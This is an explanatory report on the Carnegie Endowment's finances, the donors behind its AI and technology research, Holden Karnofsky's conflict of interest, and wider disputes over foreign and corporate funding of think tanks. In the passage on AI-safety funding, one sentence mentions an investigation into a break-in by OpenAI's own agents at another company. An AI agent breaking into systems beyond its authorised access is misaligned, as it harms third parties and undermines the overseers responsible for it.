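# Who funds the Carnegie Endowment's AI work, and the dispute over think-tank transparency

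## Where Carnegie's money comes from

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a think tank, a research organisation that studies public policy and tries to influence it. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. It has its main office in Washington, centres in Brussels, Berlin, Beirut, New Delhi and Singapore, and a California office in Palo Alto. According to its *Support Carnegie* page, its network has more than 200 experts. They write about nuclear weapons, Russia, China, democracy, climate change and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Carnegie has also run unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese specialists. Under US tax law it is a 501(c)(3) charity, so donors can make tax-deductible gifts to it. It takes no institutional positions on policy, and its scholars publish under their own names.

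Avril Haines, the US Director of National Intelligence from 2021 to 2025, became Carnegie's eleventh president on September 28, 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced her appointment in June, and its *Senior Leadership* page now lists her as president. She succeeded Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court. Announcing his departure in January, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) credited him with building up its AI expertise and opening its offices in Berlin, Singapore and Palo Alto. The accounts below date from his presidency.

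### The endowment, the gifts and the rest

The Carnegie Endowment's *Annual Report* (2024) contains accounts and a donor list for fiscal 2024, which ended on June 30, 2024. Carnegie's *Annual Reports* page also links to a 2025 edition.

An endowment is a pool of invested money that an institution means to keep. Each year Carnegie moves part of the investment return into its operating budget and leaves the rest invested. In fiscal 2024 the investments returned about $39.0 million after costs. Carnegie used $17.3 million for operations and retained $21.8 million. The annual report gives no payout rate, but $17.3 million is about 3.9 percent of the $446.7 million in long-term investments that Carnegie held at the start of the year. No donor has to renew this money, which is why Carnegie describes the endowment as the cornerstone of its ability to work as an independent institution.

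Donors can still direct how endowment money is spent. Japan's government gave $7 million to endow a chair "for a World Without Nuclear Weapons", and the income from such a gift pays for the post. Carnegie's accounts list the entire fiscal 2024 endowment payout under funds with donor restrictions.

Gifts from living donors and working foundations are Carnegie's largest source of income, at $54.6 million. Of that, $51.4 million, or 94 percent, was restricted, meaning Carnegie may spend it only for a named purpose, programme or period. If a foundation paid for a study of nuclear escalation, for example, Carnegie could not use the money to cover a shortfall in its Africa programme. When Carnegie spends the money as the donor asked, or the period the donor set arrives, its accountants "release" the sum into the unrestricted column. They released $46.4 million in fiscal 2024, equal to 93 percent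 of the year's operating expenses.

General gifts support the institution as a whole. Carnegie's management values them because they can pay for rent, salaries or a new line of research that no foundation has yet agreed to fund. In its annual report, Carnegie thanks the trustees, the Open Society Foundations, the Dhanam Foundation and Germany's Robert Bosch Stiftung for general support. Only $3.2 million of the year's contributions had no restrictions, but that figure understates general support because accountants count the later instalments of a multi-year general gift as restricted by time.

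Companies can fund a particular programme or join the Corporate Circle, Carnegie's membership scheme for business. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Corporate Circle* page, members get monthly briefings, roundtables led by Carnegie scholars, private briefings for a group or a single company, and selected analysis. The page lists no price, but the fiscal 2024 donor list gives a rough idea. Of the ten donors it labels as Corporate Circle, nine, including BP, Citadel, JPMorgan Chase, Nvidia and Shell, each gave between $25,000 and $99,999. Those nine gave at most $900,000 in total, under 2 percent of the year's contributions. Google, the tenth, gave more, but its total also includes money for technology research, and the list does not separate the two.

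The US government provided $877,662, which the accounts list separately from contributions. The donor list includes four federal bodies: the military's European Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Department of Energy and the US Mission to the European Union. Their money funded work on Russia, nuclear policy and Europe. The accounts have no separate line for foreign governments, so their gifts are included in the contributions total.

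| Operating revenue, fiscal 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions of cash and other financial assets | $54.6 million | 73.5% |
| Payout from investments | $17.3 million | 23.2% |
| Rent | $1.2 million | 1.6% |
| US government | $0.9 million | 1.2% |
| Donated goods and services | $0.2 million | 0.2% |
| Publications and other | $0.2 million | 0.2% |
| Total | $74.3 million | |

Against this income, Carnegie had operating expenses of $49.9 million, of which $40.7 million went to programmes, $7.1 million to management and $2.1 million to fundraising. The $17.3 million payout covered about 35 percent of these expenses. Rent, federal money and the other small items brought the share to a little under 40 percent, which leaves Carnegie to raise roughly $30 million a year from donors.

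Carnegie's net assets, meaning everything it owned less everything it owed, stood at $526.4 million in June 2024, more than ten years of spending at the fiscal 2024 rate. Carnegie cannot freely use most of that to replace donations, because $485.0 million of it carried donor restrictions. The remaining $41.5 million does not show how much cash was available, since net assets include property as well as investments. Carnegie could survive the loss of any one funder, but it could not keep its present size on the endowment alone without drawing the fund down much faster.

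### Why income jumps from year to year

In fiscal 2024, contributions to Carnegie exceeded its operating expenses by almost $5 million, and its total operating revenue exceeded those expenses by $24.4 million. Most of that surplus, $22.3 million, was restricted money for later years. Carnegie's cash fell from $18.2 million to $10.6 million over the year, while it put $9.8 million into short-term investments.

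Pledges explain part of the gap. Under US accounting rules, a nonprofit generally records an unconditional promise as income when the donor makes it, even if the cash will arrive over several years. If a foundation promises $3 million in three equal annual instalments, Carnegie records about $3 million from that grant in the first year and nothing in the next two, even if it spends the money evenly across all three. At the end of fiscal 2024, donors owed Carnegie $28.4 million in pledges, up from $21.7 million a year earlier.

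The other part is gifts to the endowment, which count as contributions in full even though Carnegie invests them and spends only the income. Carnegie reported raising $27 million in new money through a campaign launched in October 2023, partly for the endowment and partly for current work. Catherine James Paglia, who then chaired the board, pledged $10 million, split between the endowment and programmes on Russia and the Middle East. A new board member pledged $5 million. Some of these pledges may fall outside fiscal 2024, since the report's narrative runs to the end of the calendar year and its accounts stop in June.

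US nonprofits file an annual tax return called Form 990. *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace*, a page in the news organisation ProPublica's database of these returns, has Carnegie's figures back to the early 2010s. From fiscal 2014 to fiscal 2024, contributions exceeded expenses only in 2020 and 2024. Contributions were $8.6 million in 2014, $40.8 million in 2020 and $33.0 million in 2023.

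Carnegie's contributions have grown relative to its expenses. They equalled 46 percent of expenses from fiscal 2014 to 2016 and 87 percent from 2022 to 2024, using multi-year totals to smooth out the pledges. The comparison is rough because some of the gifts went into the endowment and weren't available to spend immediately, but the direction is clear enough. Annual expenses grew by about $20 million over the decade, and fundraising grew faster. Carnegie once relied mainly on its endowment, but it now has to raise a good part of its budget from donors every few years.

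The Form 990 totals do not match those in the annual report. For fiscal 2024 ProPublica shows revenue of $86.8 million and expenses of $52.6 million, against $74.3 million and $49.9 million in Carnegie's own statement of operations. Contributions and net assets are identical in the two documents. Nearly all of the difference in revenue comes from investments:

- The annual report includes in operating revenue only the $17.3 million that Carnegie paid out to itself.
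- The tax return includes $4.2 million of investment income and $25.7 million from sales of assets, whether or not Carnegie spent any of it.

Without these sums and the $167,250 of donated goods and services that appears only in the annual report, the two revenue totals agree to within three dollars, at about $56.9 million. The annual report appears to state investment returns after deducting investment managers' fees, which probably explains the gap in expenses.

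The revenue on Carnegie's tax return can change by millions of dollars without any donor giving more or less, if its managers sell a large holding in one year and not the next. According to ProPublica, revenue fell 21 percent between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2023, from $75.9 million to $59.9 million, while expenses rose 19 percent. Revenue fell mostly because the amount from asset sales dropped by $17.0 million. Contributions fell by only $0.8 million.

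### How to read the donor list

Carnegie's annual report lists its donors by name in seven bands by size of donation, without exact sums. The lowest band is $5,000 to $24,999. The next five start at $25,000, $100,000, $250,000, $550,000 and $1 million, and the top band is $2 million or more. Under each name, the report gives the programme or centre the donor supported, or "General".

The list covers cash received between July 1, 2023 and June 30, 2024, while the accounts also include pledges. The foundation in the earlier example, which gives $3 million over three years, would appear in the $1 million band in three annual lists and never in the top band. A donor who has pledged a large sum but paid none of it would not appear at all.

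A band also covers everything a donor gave in the year. The Ford Foundation's entry names five programmes and centres under a single band of $2 million or more, and the list does not show how the money was divided among them. The labels also do not always show whether funding was restricted. In one chapter of the report, Carnegie thanks the Open Society Foundations for unrestricted support, but the donor's entry names six regional centres and programmes and omits "General".

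People who give less than $5,000 are not listed. Some of them give through Carnegie's website. In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Carnegie Endowment discloses breach exposing contact and donor information* that an intrusion at Carnegie's online donation vendor had exposed a small portion of its contacts.

Seven donors gave $2 million or more in fiscal 2024.

| Donor | Programmes and centres listed |
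|---|---|
| Carnegie Corporation of New York | Carnegie China; Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center; Nuclear Policy |
| Ford Foundation | Carnegie China; Democracy, Conflict, and Governance; Middle East Center; Middle East; Technology and International Affairs |
| Founders Pledge | Nuclear Policy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan | Nuclear Policy |
| Open Society Foundations | Carnegie China; Carnegie Europe; Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center; Middle East Center; Europe; Russia and Eurasia |
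| Robert & Ardis James Foundation | General |
| Steven and Roberta Denning / Sage Foundation | Asia; General; Sustainability, Climate, and Geopolitics |

Carnegie Corporation of New York, also created by Andrew Carnegie, is a separate grantmaking foundation that does not own or run the Carnegie Endowment. It has changed its name to the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, according to its *Carnegie Reporter* page, so later donor lists may use that name. It has funded the Endowment for several years. OpenGrants' *Grants paid by Carnegie Corporation of New York*, an aggregator's table, records 52 grants to the Endowment worth $16.7 million in total, the latest in 2025.

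Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs commit part of their wealth to good causes, reached the top band with a gift of over $2.5 million for one project. The project is on how to keep a conflict between the United States and Russia or China from escalating catastrophically. The James foundation's entry, by contrast, is labeled only "General".

Another seven donors gave between $1 million and $2 million. They include the Hewlett and Packard foundations, the Pritzker Traubert Foundation and the Sequoia Climate Foundation, and several of the seven paid for work on technology. Together, the fourteen donors in the top two bands gave at least $21 million. Carnegie received roughly $48 million in cash from contributions that year, going by the accounts and allowing for the growth in unpaid pledges, so the fourteen supplied at least two-fifths of it.

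Eighteen of the thirty trustees in the 2024 report appear in the donor list under their own names, with gifts ranging from the lowest band to the highest. Steven Denning, whose gifts with Roberta Denning helped found the climate programme in 2022, was the board's vice chair. Cuéllar, Carnegie's president and therefore a trustee, gave between $5,000 and $24,999.

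## Who pays for Carnegie's technology and AI work

Much of Carnegie's writing on AI comes from its Technology and International Affairs Program. According to Carnegie's *About the Technology and International Affairs Program* page, the programme covers AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology and the "information environment", roughly the way news, propaganda and rumour spread. Fourteen donors are listed as supporting the programme in Carnegie's fiscal 2024 donor list, and ten of them supported nothing else at Carnegie that year.

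| Donation band | Gave to this programme alone | Also gave to other work |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million or more | | Ford Foundation |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | Patrick J. McGovern Foundation; Tides Foundation | David & Lucile Packard Foundation; William and Flora Hewlett Foundation |
| $550,000 to $999,999 | | Google |
| $250,000 to $549,999 | Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Tom Crowley; Princeton University | |
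| $100,000 to $249,999 | Omidyar Network; OpenAI; Paul H. Klingenstein and Kathleen R. Bole Family Fund | |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | Global Affairs Canada; Royal United Services Institute | |

McGovern and Tides are the clearest AI funders among the fourteen. In its 2024 annual report, the Carnegie Endowment thanks both for supporting its projects and dialogues on how AI affects global policy, and puts the McGovern gift at $1 million. The McGovern Foundation, funded by a technology publisher's fortune, specialises in AI and data projects with a social purpose. Tides largely passes on money for other donors, so the list does not show whose money Carnegie received through it.

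For most of the other donors, Carnegie lists only the name of the programme they funded. Princeton's money is listed as being for the programme's Information Environment Project. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave between $100,000 and $249,999, but Carnegie does not state what the money was for. Global Affairs Canada is Canada's foreign ministry, and the Royal United Services Institute is a British defence think tank. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, is not in the fiscal 2024 list.

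### How much the programme receives

The ten donors that supported only this programme gave between $3.1 million and $6.6 million in total. The lower total is based on the smallest amount in each donor's band (two gifts of $1 million, three of $250,000, three of $100,000 and two of $25,000), and the higher total is based on the largest.

Funders' own tax filings probably narrow this range. Grantable, a company that compiles grants from Form 990 returns, lists a single Tides grant to Carnegie, for exactly $1 million, in 2023. If the two entries refer to that grant and the $1 million McGovern gift, the ten donors gave at most $4.6 million.

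Neither range gives the programme's budget. Ford, Packard, Hewlett and Google gave Carnegie at least $4.55 million between them, but Carnegie does not publish how much of that went to technology. The programme may also use general gifts or endowment income. Because the donor list records cash as it arrives, a payment from fiscal 2024 could cover salaries in 2025. Carnegie's accounts don't show the programme's budget either, because they put the spending of all its programmes on one line.

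The programme labels on Carnegie's list of supporters may not be fully reliable. Carnegie lists the Packard Foundation as a supporter of its technology programme, its democracy programme and its Global Order and Institutions Program, and of Carnegie in general. Packard's grants database has one grant to Carnegie from 2023, for $1,125,000 over three years. The grant's stated purposes match Carnegie's labels, except that Packard lists the Nuclear Policy Program instead of the technology programme. One of the two may have made a mistake. But Grantable counts two Packard grants in 2022 and 2023, totalling $1,225,000, so a separate $100,000 grant could also explain the technology label.

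Working out the AI share is harder still, because the programme has three other subjects. Of the dozen or so researchers and directors now on its staff page, four have profiles that describe AI as their main subject: Anton Leicht, Scott Singer, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy. Others work on biotechnology or the information environment, and several profiles mention no speciality. This 2026 headcount can't be converted into a share of the money from fiscal 2024, particularly because some of Carnegie's best-known AI work takes place in other programmes.

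### Open Philanthropy's two grants

Matt Sheehan, who researches China for Carnegie, is not on the technology programme's staff page. In November, he and a co-author published an article on Chinese reactions to proposals for slowing AI development. Carnegie lists the article under its Asia Program and its China AI Initiative. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has given money for Sheehan's work on international AI governance. Its funds come mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

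In March 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $597,717 over two years for a research project that Sheehan led, according to *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2025), a page on the website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The same page records another two-year grant, made in April 2025, of $443,732 for research on "the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies". This grant followed an open request for proposals on the responsible governance of AI and appears to be the grantmaker's latest AI grant to Carnegie.

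The grants add up to $1.04 million, or about $260,000 for each of the four funded years. Carnegie spent $49.9 million in fiscal 2024, so Open Philanthropy's AI grants have covered about 0.5 percent of its spending in a typical recent year. They matter more to Sheehan than that share suggests, because $260,000 a year could pay for a good part of a small research project. Carnegie does not publish his project's budget.

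Other Washington think tanks have received much more. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* describes a three-year grant of $5,149,398 to that defence think tank for work on AI policy. That is about $1.7 million a year, more than six times Carnegie's annual rate. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving in its top band, for donors of $1 million or more in the calendar year.

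Open Philanthropy is missing from Carnegie's fiscal 2024 donor list, although its first grant was meant to last until about March 2024. The most likely explanation is that Carnegie received all the money before July 2023, but an intermediary may have made the payment instead. Grantable records two grants to Carnegie in 2022 and 2023, totaling $1,019,717, from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charity that holds and distributes money for other donors. That total is exactly $422,000 more than Open Philanthropy's first grant. The matching last three digits suggest that one of the two grants was Open Philanthropy's money, but they don't prove it. Carnegie's *Technology and International Affairs Program* donor page does name Open Philanthropy, without a date or an amount.

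### AI money elsewhere in Carnegie

Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, supported Carnegie's unofficial talks on AI between American and Chinese specialists. Carnegie's donor list places it under the Asia Program, in the $25,000 to $99,999 range. Carnegie also thanks the Rockefeller Foundation for a high-level AI discussion at the foundation's conference centre in Bellagio, Italy. The list labels Rockefeller's entry only "General", so a reader searching for technology funders would miss it.

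In 2025, Packard gave Carnegie $200,000 for a one-year project to map AI's benefits and risks for democracy. The grant came from Packard's programme on democracy and rights, and the foundation's database does not show which Carnegie programme received it. In 2026, Packard gave another $900,000 over three years for the core costs of Carnegie's democracy programme, whose listed subjects include pro-democratic uses of new technology. Some of that money may also pay for AI research.

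Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a prominent AI investor, gave between $250,000 and $549,999 to Carnegie California. The list doesn't include the gift's purpose, so it may not have been for AI work. Carnegie California works on technology, relations across the Pacific, and state and local government, and it has been helping California's government develop a platform for public deliberation.

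AI companies give to Carnegie in several ways. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, gave through the Corporate Circle. The Indian subsidiaries of Google, Microsoft and Facebook each gave between $25,000 and $99,999 to Carnegie India, and the Japanese arm of Amazon Web Services gave an amount in the same range to the Asia Program. Two Amazon companies and LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, each made a smaller gift to Carnegie India.

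Six corporate groups (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) together gave Carnegie between $0.8 million and $1.8 million in one year, roughly 2 to 4 percent of the cash it received from donors. Much of this money may have had nothing to do with AI, since these companies also have interests in Indian regulation, cybersecurity and trade. Even so, Google's main gift alone was at least $550,000, more than twice the average of Open Philanthropy's grants per funded year.

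### Holden Karnofsky's move to Carnegie

Open Philanthropy is also connected to Carnegie through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who left in April 2024 to become a visiting scholar in Carnegie's California office. Karnofsky (2024) explained the move in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good. He wrote that he would study which AI capabilities could raise the risk of a global catastrophe, how to detect them early and what protections they would require. He had already been doing this for about a year.

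Karnofsky said he was leaving because he no longer did much grantmaking and people were confused about his role. He wanted to get away from the power a funder has over people who hope for its money. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit if outsiders could see more clearly who chose its grants, particularly because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president and a co-founder of Anthropic, a large AI company. Through her he had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He kept his seat on Open Philanthropy's board, at least for the time being.

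Carnegie appealed to him partly because it was outside his usual circle. He wanted to interest foreign-policy specialists in AI risk, and he named Sheehan as one of the Carnegie scholars already working on it. He did not mention in the post that Open Philanthropy had funded Sheehan's project.

A reader replied that the conflict of interest seemed more alarming at a think tank that tries to influence national policy. The reader guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people with the most money to lose from a pause in AI development, and said he could at least sell the shares. Karnofsky answered that his wife did not plan to sell all her shares. He wrote that the decision was hers and that the shares carried voting rights, so selling or giving them all away could affect how the company was governed. He also doubted that a sale would help much, because nobody could call him impartial while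 he was married to the company's president.

He accepted that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away", but said the Carnegie post gave him no control over grants, only time to make arguments that others could judge. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would reduce the value of the shares if it had any effect, though he did not expect everyone to find that reassuring.

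The disclosure was unusually frank, but it appeared on an internet forum, and a congressional aide reading a Carnegie paper might not have seen it. In early 2025 Karnofsky left Carnegie for Anthropic. Within about a year he had moved from a funder of AI policy research to a think tank that receives such funding, and then to a company with a large stake in the resulting policies.

### The argument over AI-safety money

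Critics of AI-safety philanthropy worry about this kind of overlap. In October 2023, the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described how Open Philanthropy funded AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics in his report complained that the fellows steered policymakers towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms that AI was already causing. They also suspected that licensing rules for powerful models would protect the leading companies from smaller competitors. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policy goals or select fellows for their belief in long-term AI risks.

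That December, Politico wrote about the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had contributed to President Biden's executive order on AI. Neither article was about Carnegie.

In September 2026 the Washington Examiner repeated the charge, this time about Anthropic. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) reported that allies of the company were backing organisations that warn of AI's possible harms. Neither the article's headline nor its summary mentions Carnegie.

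Much of the dispute depends on whom safety rules would benefit. Karnofsky's defence assumes that they would cost AI companies money. The critics answer that a rule can be expensive for Anthropic and still help it, if smaller competitors can't afford to comply. Chinese state media made a similar accusation in response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that called for slower AI development. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) describes editorials that accused American AI companies of using fear of China to justify "regulatory moats" against domestic rivals.

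Sheehan and Zhuang reported these suspicions at some length, along with Chinese specialists' doubts about Amodei's motives. They concluded that China's technology and policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it. Supporters of a slowdown would probably welcome that finding. The article appeared while Open Philanthropy's second grant was still running. Readers can check its Chinese sources, but they cannot tell from the text whether a different funder would have led to a different conclusion.

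Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, published in The Next Web, Stan (2026) argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was therefore coming to depend on those companies' market value. Her example was Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee that OpenAI brought in to help investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own agents at another company. If she is right, a fall in AI shares could reduce the budgets of groups that scrutinize the industry, whatever the donors think of their findings.

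This objection is weaker against Carnegie than against an organisation that depends on AI-safety grants. Carnegie could replace $260,000 a year from its other income, though Sheehan's project might shrink or stop while Carnegie looked for the money. Carnegie as a whole receives more in direct gifts from AI companies, and those companies do not want the same things from Washington.

Carnegie says its donors have no influence over findings, may not approve drafts in advance and do not choose who takes part in a project. Its technology programme claims on its website that more than a century of independence insulates it from "industry and government capture". Carnegie's rules, if it follows them, protect a study once it has begun, but they don't prevent a funder from deciding which studies begin. Carnegie applied for its 2025 grant from Open Philanthropy in response to a call for work on a subject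 the funder had already chosen.

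## Foreign government and corporate money: the charge of influence and the replies

Critics' harsher charge is that some foreign governments pay for lobbying under the name of research. Norway is the best-documented case. *Foreign Powers Buy Influence at Think Tanks* (Lipton, Williams and Confessore, 2014), a New York Times investigation, described a $5 million agreement between Norway's foreign ministry and the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank. According to the project documents, the centre was asked to persuade American officials to double US spending on protecting the world's forests, to $500 million a year. When the reporters showed the centre's chief operating officer its emails with Norway, he said "Yikes" and promised to consult a lawyer.

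The reporters counted at least 64 foreign governments, state-controlled bodies and officials that had given money to 28 American research organisations since 2011. They estimated that the total was at least $92 million over four years. Their examples came from the Center for Global Development, the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Atlantic Council, not from Carnegie.

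Much of the written evidence came from Norway because its open-records law gave the reporters access to official correspondence. For Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, they had to rely more on interviews and public statements. The investigation therefore cannot show whether Norway asked more of its grantees than the Gulf states did or whether its records were just more accessible.

### What a donor might get

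The clearest kind of influence is an agreement that settles the conclusion before the research begins. *Big Ideas and Big Money*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a think tank that wants a less militarised American foreign policy, describes something close to this. In 2016 the Center for a New American Security received $250,000 for a private report on the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that had made it harder for the Emirates to import armed drones. The centre's chief executive sent the Emirati ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The ambassador later wrote that the finished study would "help push the debate in the right direction". Four years later the United States announced plans to sell the Emirates armed drones, but the brief does not link the study to that decision. The Quincy Institute calls such arrangements rare.

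Self-censorship is harder to document. Saleem Ali, one of the first visiting fellows at Brookings's centre in Qatar, told Lipton and colleagues that criticism of the Qatari government was a "no-go zone". Qatar had agreed in 2013 to give Brookings $14.8 million over four years. Brookings replied that its Qatar centre had published reports that questioned the government's education reforms and criticised its support for militants in Syria.

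In a case at the Center for American Progress, there was no reported request from a donor. The centre had previously received more than $500,000 a year from the Emirates, a Saudi ally. After the murder of Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, it drafted a statement calling for consequences for Saudi Arabia, then dropped the demand after an email exchange among its national security staff. The staff may have been thinking of the money, or may have preferred milder wording.

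Funding can also determine which subjects a think tank studies. John Hamre, then president of CSIS, recalled that he had never heard of the "High North", Norway's name for its Arctic region, until Norwegian officials invited him to a presentation. Norway then began paying for an Arctic programme at CSIS. In 2013 the programme's scholars urged the Obama administration to increase its military presence in the Arctic, as Norway wanted. They may have reached that view honestly, but without Norway's money CSIS might not have studied the question.

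Other donors want access to officials. An internal report for Norway's foreign ministry said that funding think tanks was one way for a small country to reach powerful people in Washington. Some think tanks advertise such access. According to the Quincy Institute, the Wilson Center offered donors of $100,000 a year "intimate and private salon discussions" with senior staff. Carnegie's Corporate Circle, which gives companies private briefings, is a milder version. Donors can benefit from these meetings even if they don't influence what scholars write.

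Finally, a donor can look for scholars who already agree with it. Japan's trade promotion agency gave CSIS at least $1.1 million over four years, and a CSIS scholar testified to the Senate in favour of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Japan wanted. Hamre said his researchers supported it because they thought it was good for the American economy. Many economists without Japanese funding thought so too. On this account, the grant gives a view a wider audience without having to change anyone's opinion. An outsider would have to know what the scholars thought before they received the money to tell this apart from persuasion.

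### How much governments give, and Carnegie's share

The Quincy Institute launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker, a public database, in 2025. It recorded more than $110 million that foreign governments and the companies they own gave to 50 American think tanks from 2019 to 2023. The United Arab Emirates gave $16.7 million, Britain $15.5 million and Qatar $9.1 million. Most of the largest donor countries were democracies allied with the United States.

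The Quincy Institute reported in a March 2026 press release, *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War*, that the think tanks it tracks received more than $25 million in foreign funding in 2024. Canada was the largest donor, at $4.4 million. The yearly average for 2019 to 2023 was about $22 million, but the tracker now covers 75 think tanks, so the higher figure is not good evidence that foreign funding has grown.

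Carnegie ranks sixth for foreign government funding in the March 2026 edition of the Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker*, with at least $13.8 million since 2019. The Atlantic Council is first, with $25.3 million. The figures are minimums because the tracker counts each donation at the bottom of its band. An earlier edition had Carnegie at $10.6 million. The $3.28 million increase exactly equals the minimum total from the 17 foreign government bodies in Carnegie's fiscal 2024 donor list.

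| Donation band | Foreign government donors, fiscal 2024, and what they supported |
|---|---|
| $2 million or more | Japan's foreign ministry (Nuclear Policy) |
| $250,000 to $549,999 | European Commission (Carnegie Europe); Sweden's aid agency (Middle East) |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Australia's defence department (Asia); Britain's foreign office (Middle East Center); Finland's foreign ministry (Russia and Eurasia); Korea Foundation (Asia); Switzerland's foreign ministry (Middle East Center); Taiwan's representative office (Asia) |
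| $25,000 to $99,999 | Canada's foreign ministry (Technology and International Affairs); Estonia's embassy (Europe); Germany's foreign office (Europe); India's foreign ministry (Carnegie India); Japan's embassy (South Asia); Japan's trade promotion agency (Russia and Eurasia); Norway's foreign ministry (Carnegie China) |
| $5,000 to $24,999 | Australia's foreign ministry (South Asia) |

The top band has no upper limit, so the tracker appears to count Japan's foreign ministry at $2 million, although the Carnegie Endowment reported a $7 million gift. If Japan paid the full sum that year, Carnegie's total since 2019 would be about $18.8 million, which would rank it third, provided the other think tanks' minimums are close to the actual amounts.

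If that gift is counted in full, the 17 bodies gave Carnegie at most about $10.3 million. Foreign governments therefore provided between 7 and 21 percent of the cash Carnegie received from donors in fiscal 2024, and most of the uncertainty is about Japan.

Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, was the only one of the 17 that Carnegie listed under its technology programme. Its gift was at most about 3 percent of what donors gave to that programme alone. Other foreign governments have also supported the programme over the years. An undated list on Carnegie's *Technology and International Affairs* page includes the foreign ministries of Australia, Estonia, Germany and the Netherlands, as well as Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. The list also covers Carnegie's Cyber Policy Initiative, so some of these governments may have funded only cybersecurity work and no work on AI.

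### The rule about liberal democracies

The Carnegie Endowment says on its *Foundation and Government Giving* page that it accepts government money only from "liberal democracies with aligned interests". Its 2024 annual report says it relies on outside ratings, such as those from the Economist and Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties.

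The Economist's index classifies countries as full democracies, flawed democracies, hybrid regimes or authoritarian regimes, while Freedom House rates them free, partly free or not free. Neither has a category called "liberal democracy". Carnegie does not publish the rating a government needs, or explain whose interests must align with whose.

The Economist's index has rated Singapore and India as flawed democracies, while Freedom House has rated both only partly free. Carnegie could therefore take money from Singapore's cyber agency and India's foreign ministry if the rule accepts flawed democracies, but not if it requires a country to be free by Freedom House's standard. Singapore's gift is undated and may predate the rule, but India's foreign ministry gave between $25,000 and $99,999 to Carnegie's centre in New Delhi in fiscal 2024. A think tank that studies Indian foreign policy has an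 obvious reason to be careful with that donor, even if the sum is small.

The rule is clearer for the Gulf states, because both ratings put Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates in their lowest category. No Gulf government appears in Carnegie's fiscal 2024 list, which sets Carnegie apart, at least for that year, from the think tanks in the best-known influence cases.

The rule applies to governments, but a state can also work through private foundations. Carnegie once had a relationship with the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong organisation whose founding chairman, Tung Chee-hwa, was also a senior member of an advisory body to the Chinese state. William Burns, who became Carnegie's president in 2015, told the Senate Intelligence Committee at his February 2021 confirmation hearing for CIA director that he had inherited the relationship and ended it soon after he arrived,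 because he was increasingly worried about Chinese influence operations. The foundation was formally private, so a rule on government funding might not have excluded it, and Burns relied on his own judgment of the donor.

The rule does not cover trustees either. Robert Zoellick, a trustee and small donor in fiscal 2024, was then chairman for the Americas of Temasek, which Singapore's government owns.

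### Japan's chair

Japan's $7 million is the largest known gift from a foreign government to Carnegie. Unlike a grant, the money went into the endowment, so the nuclear policy chair depends on the income from it, which would be roughly $270,000 a year at Carnegie's fiscal 2024 payout rate.

A government that funds a think tank through annual grants can threaten not to renew them. Japan gave up most of that power when it endowed the chair, so the holder has less reason to fear offending Japan. In exchange, Japan set the chair's subject and put its name on the post for as long as the endowment lasts.

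It is not obvious which conclusions Japan would want, because its governments have long called for the abolition of nuclear weapons while relying on American ones for protection. The same paper could support one part of Japanese policy and conflict with another.

The gift also helped support the executive in charge of much of Carnegie's AI work. George Perkovich, the first holder of the chair, was then the vice president overseeing both the Nuclear Policy Program and the Technology and International Affairs Program. The technology programme's donor list does not show this connection, because Japan is not on it. The connection is not evidence that Japan influenced the work.

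### Oil, weapons and other business

Two years later, the Times turned to think tanks' corporate donors. *How Think Tanks Amplify Corporate America's Influence* (Lipton and Williams, 2016) described how Brookings vouched for an $8 billion redevelopment in San Francisco by Lennar, one of the country's largest home builders.

The energy industry's gifts to Carnegie were small. In fiscal 2024, BP, Chevron, Eni, ExxonMobil and Shell each gave between $25,000 and $99,999. Together they gave less than $500,000, which was less than AI companies gave. The Sequoia Climate Foundation alone gave at least twice that total for work on climate. Chevron's gift and part of ExxonMobil's went to the Russia and Eurasia Program. Both companies produce oil in Kazakhstan, so they have a commercial interest in the program's subject.

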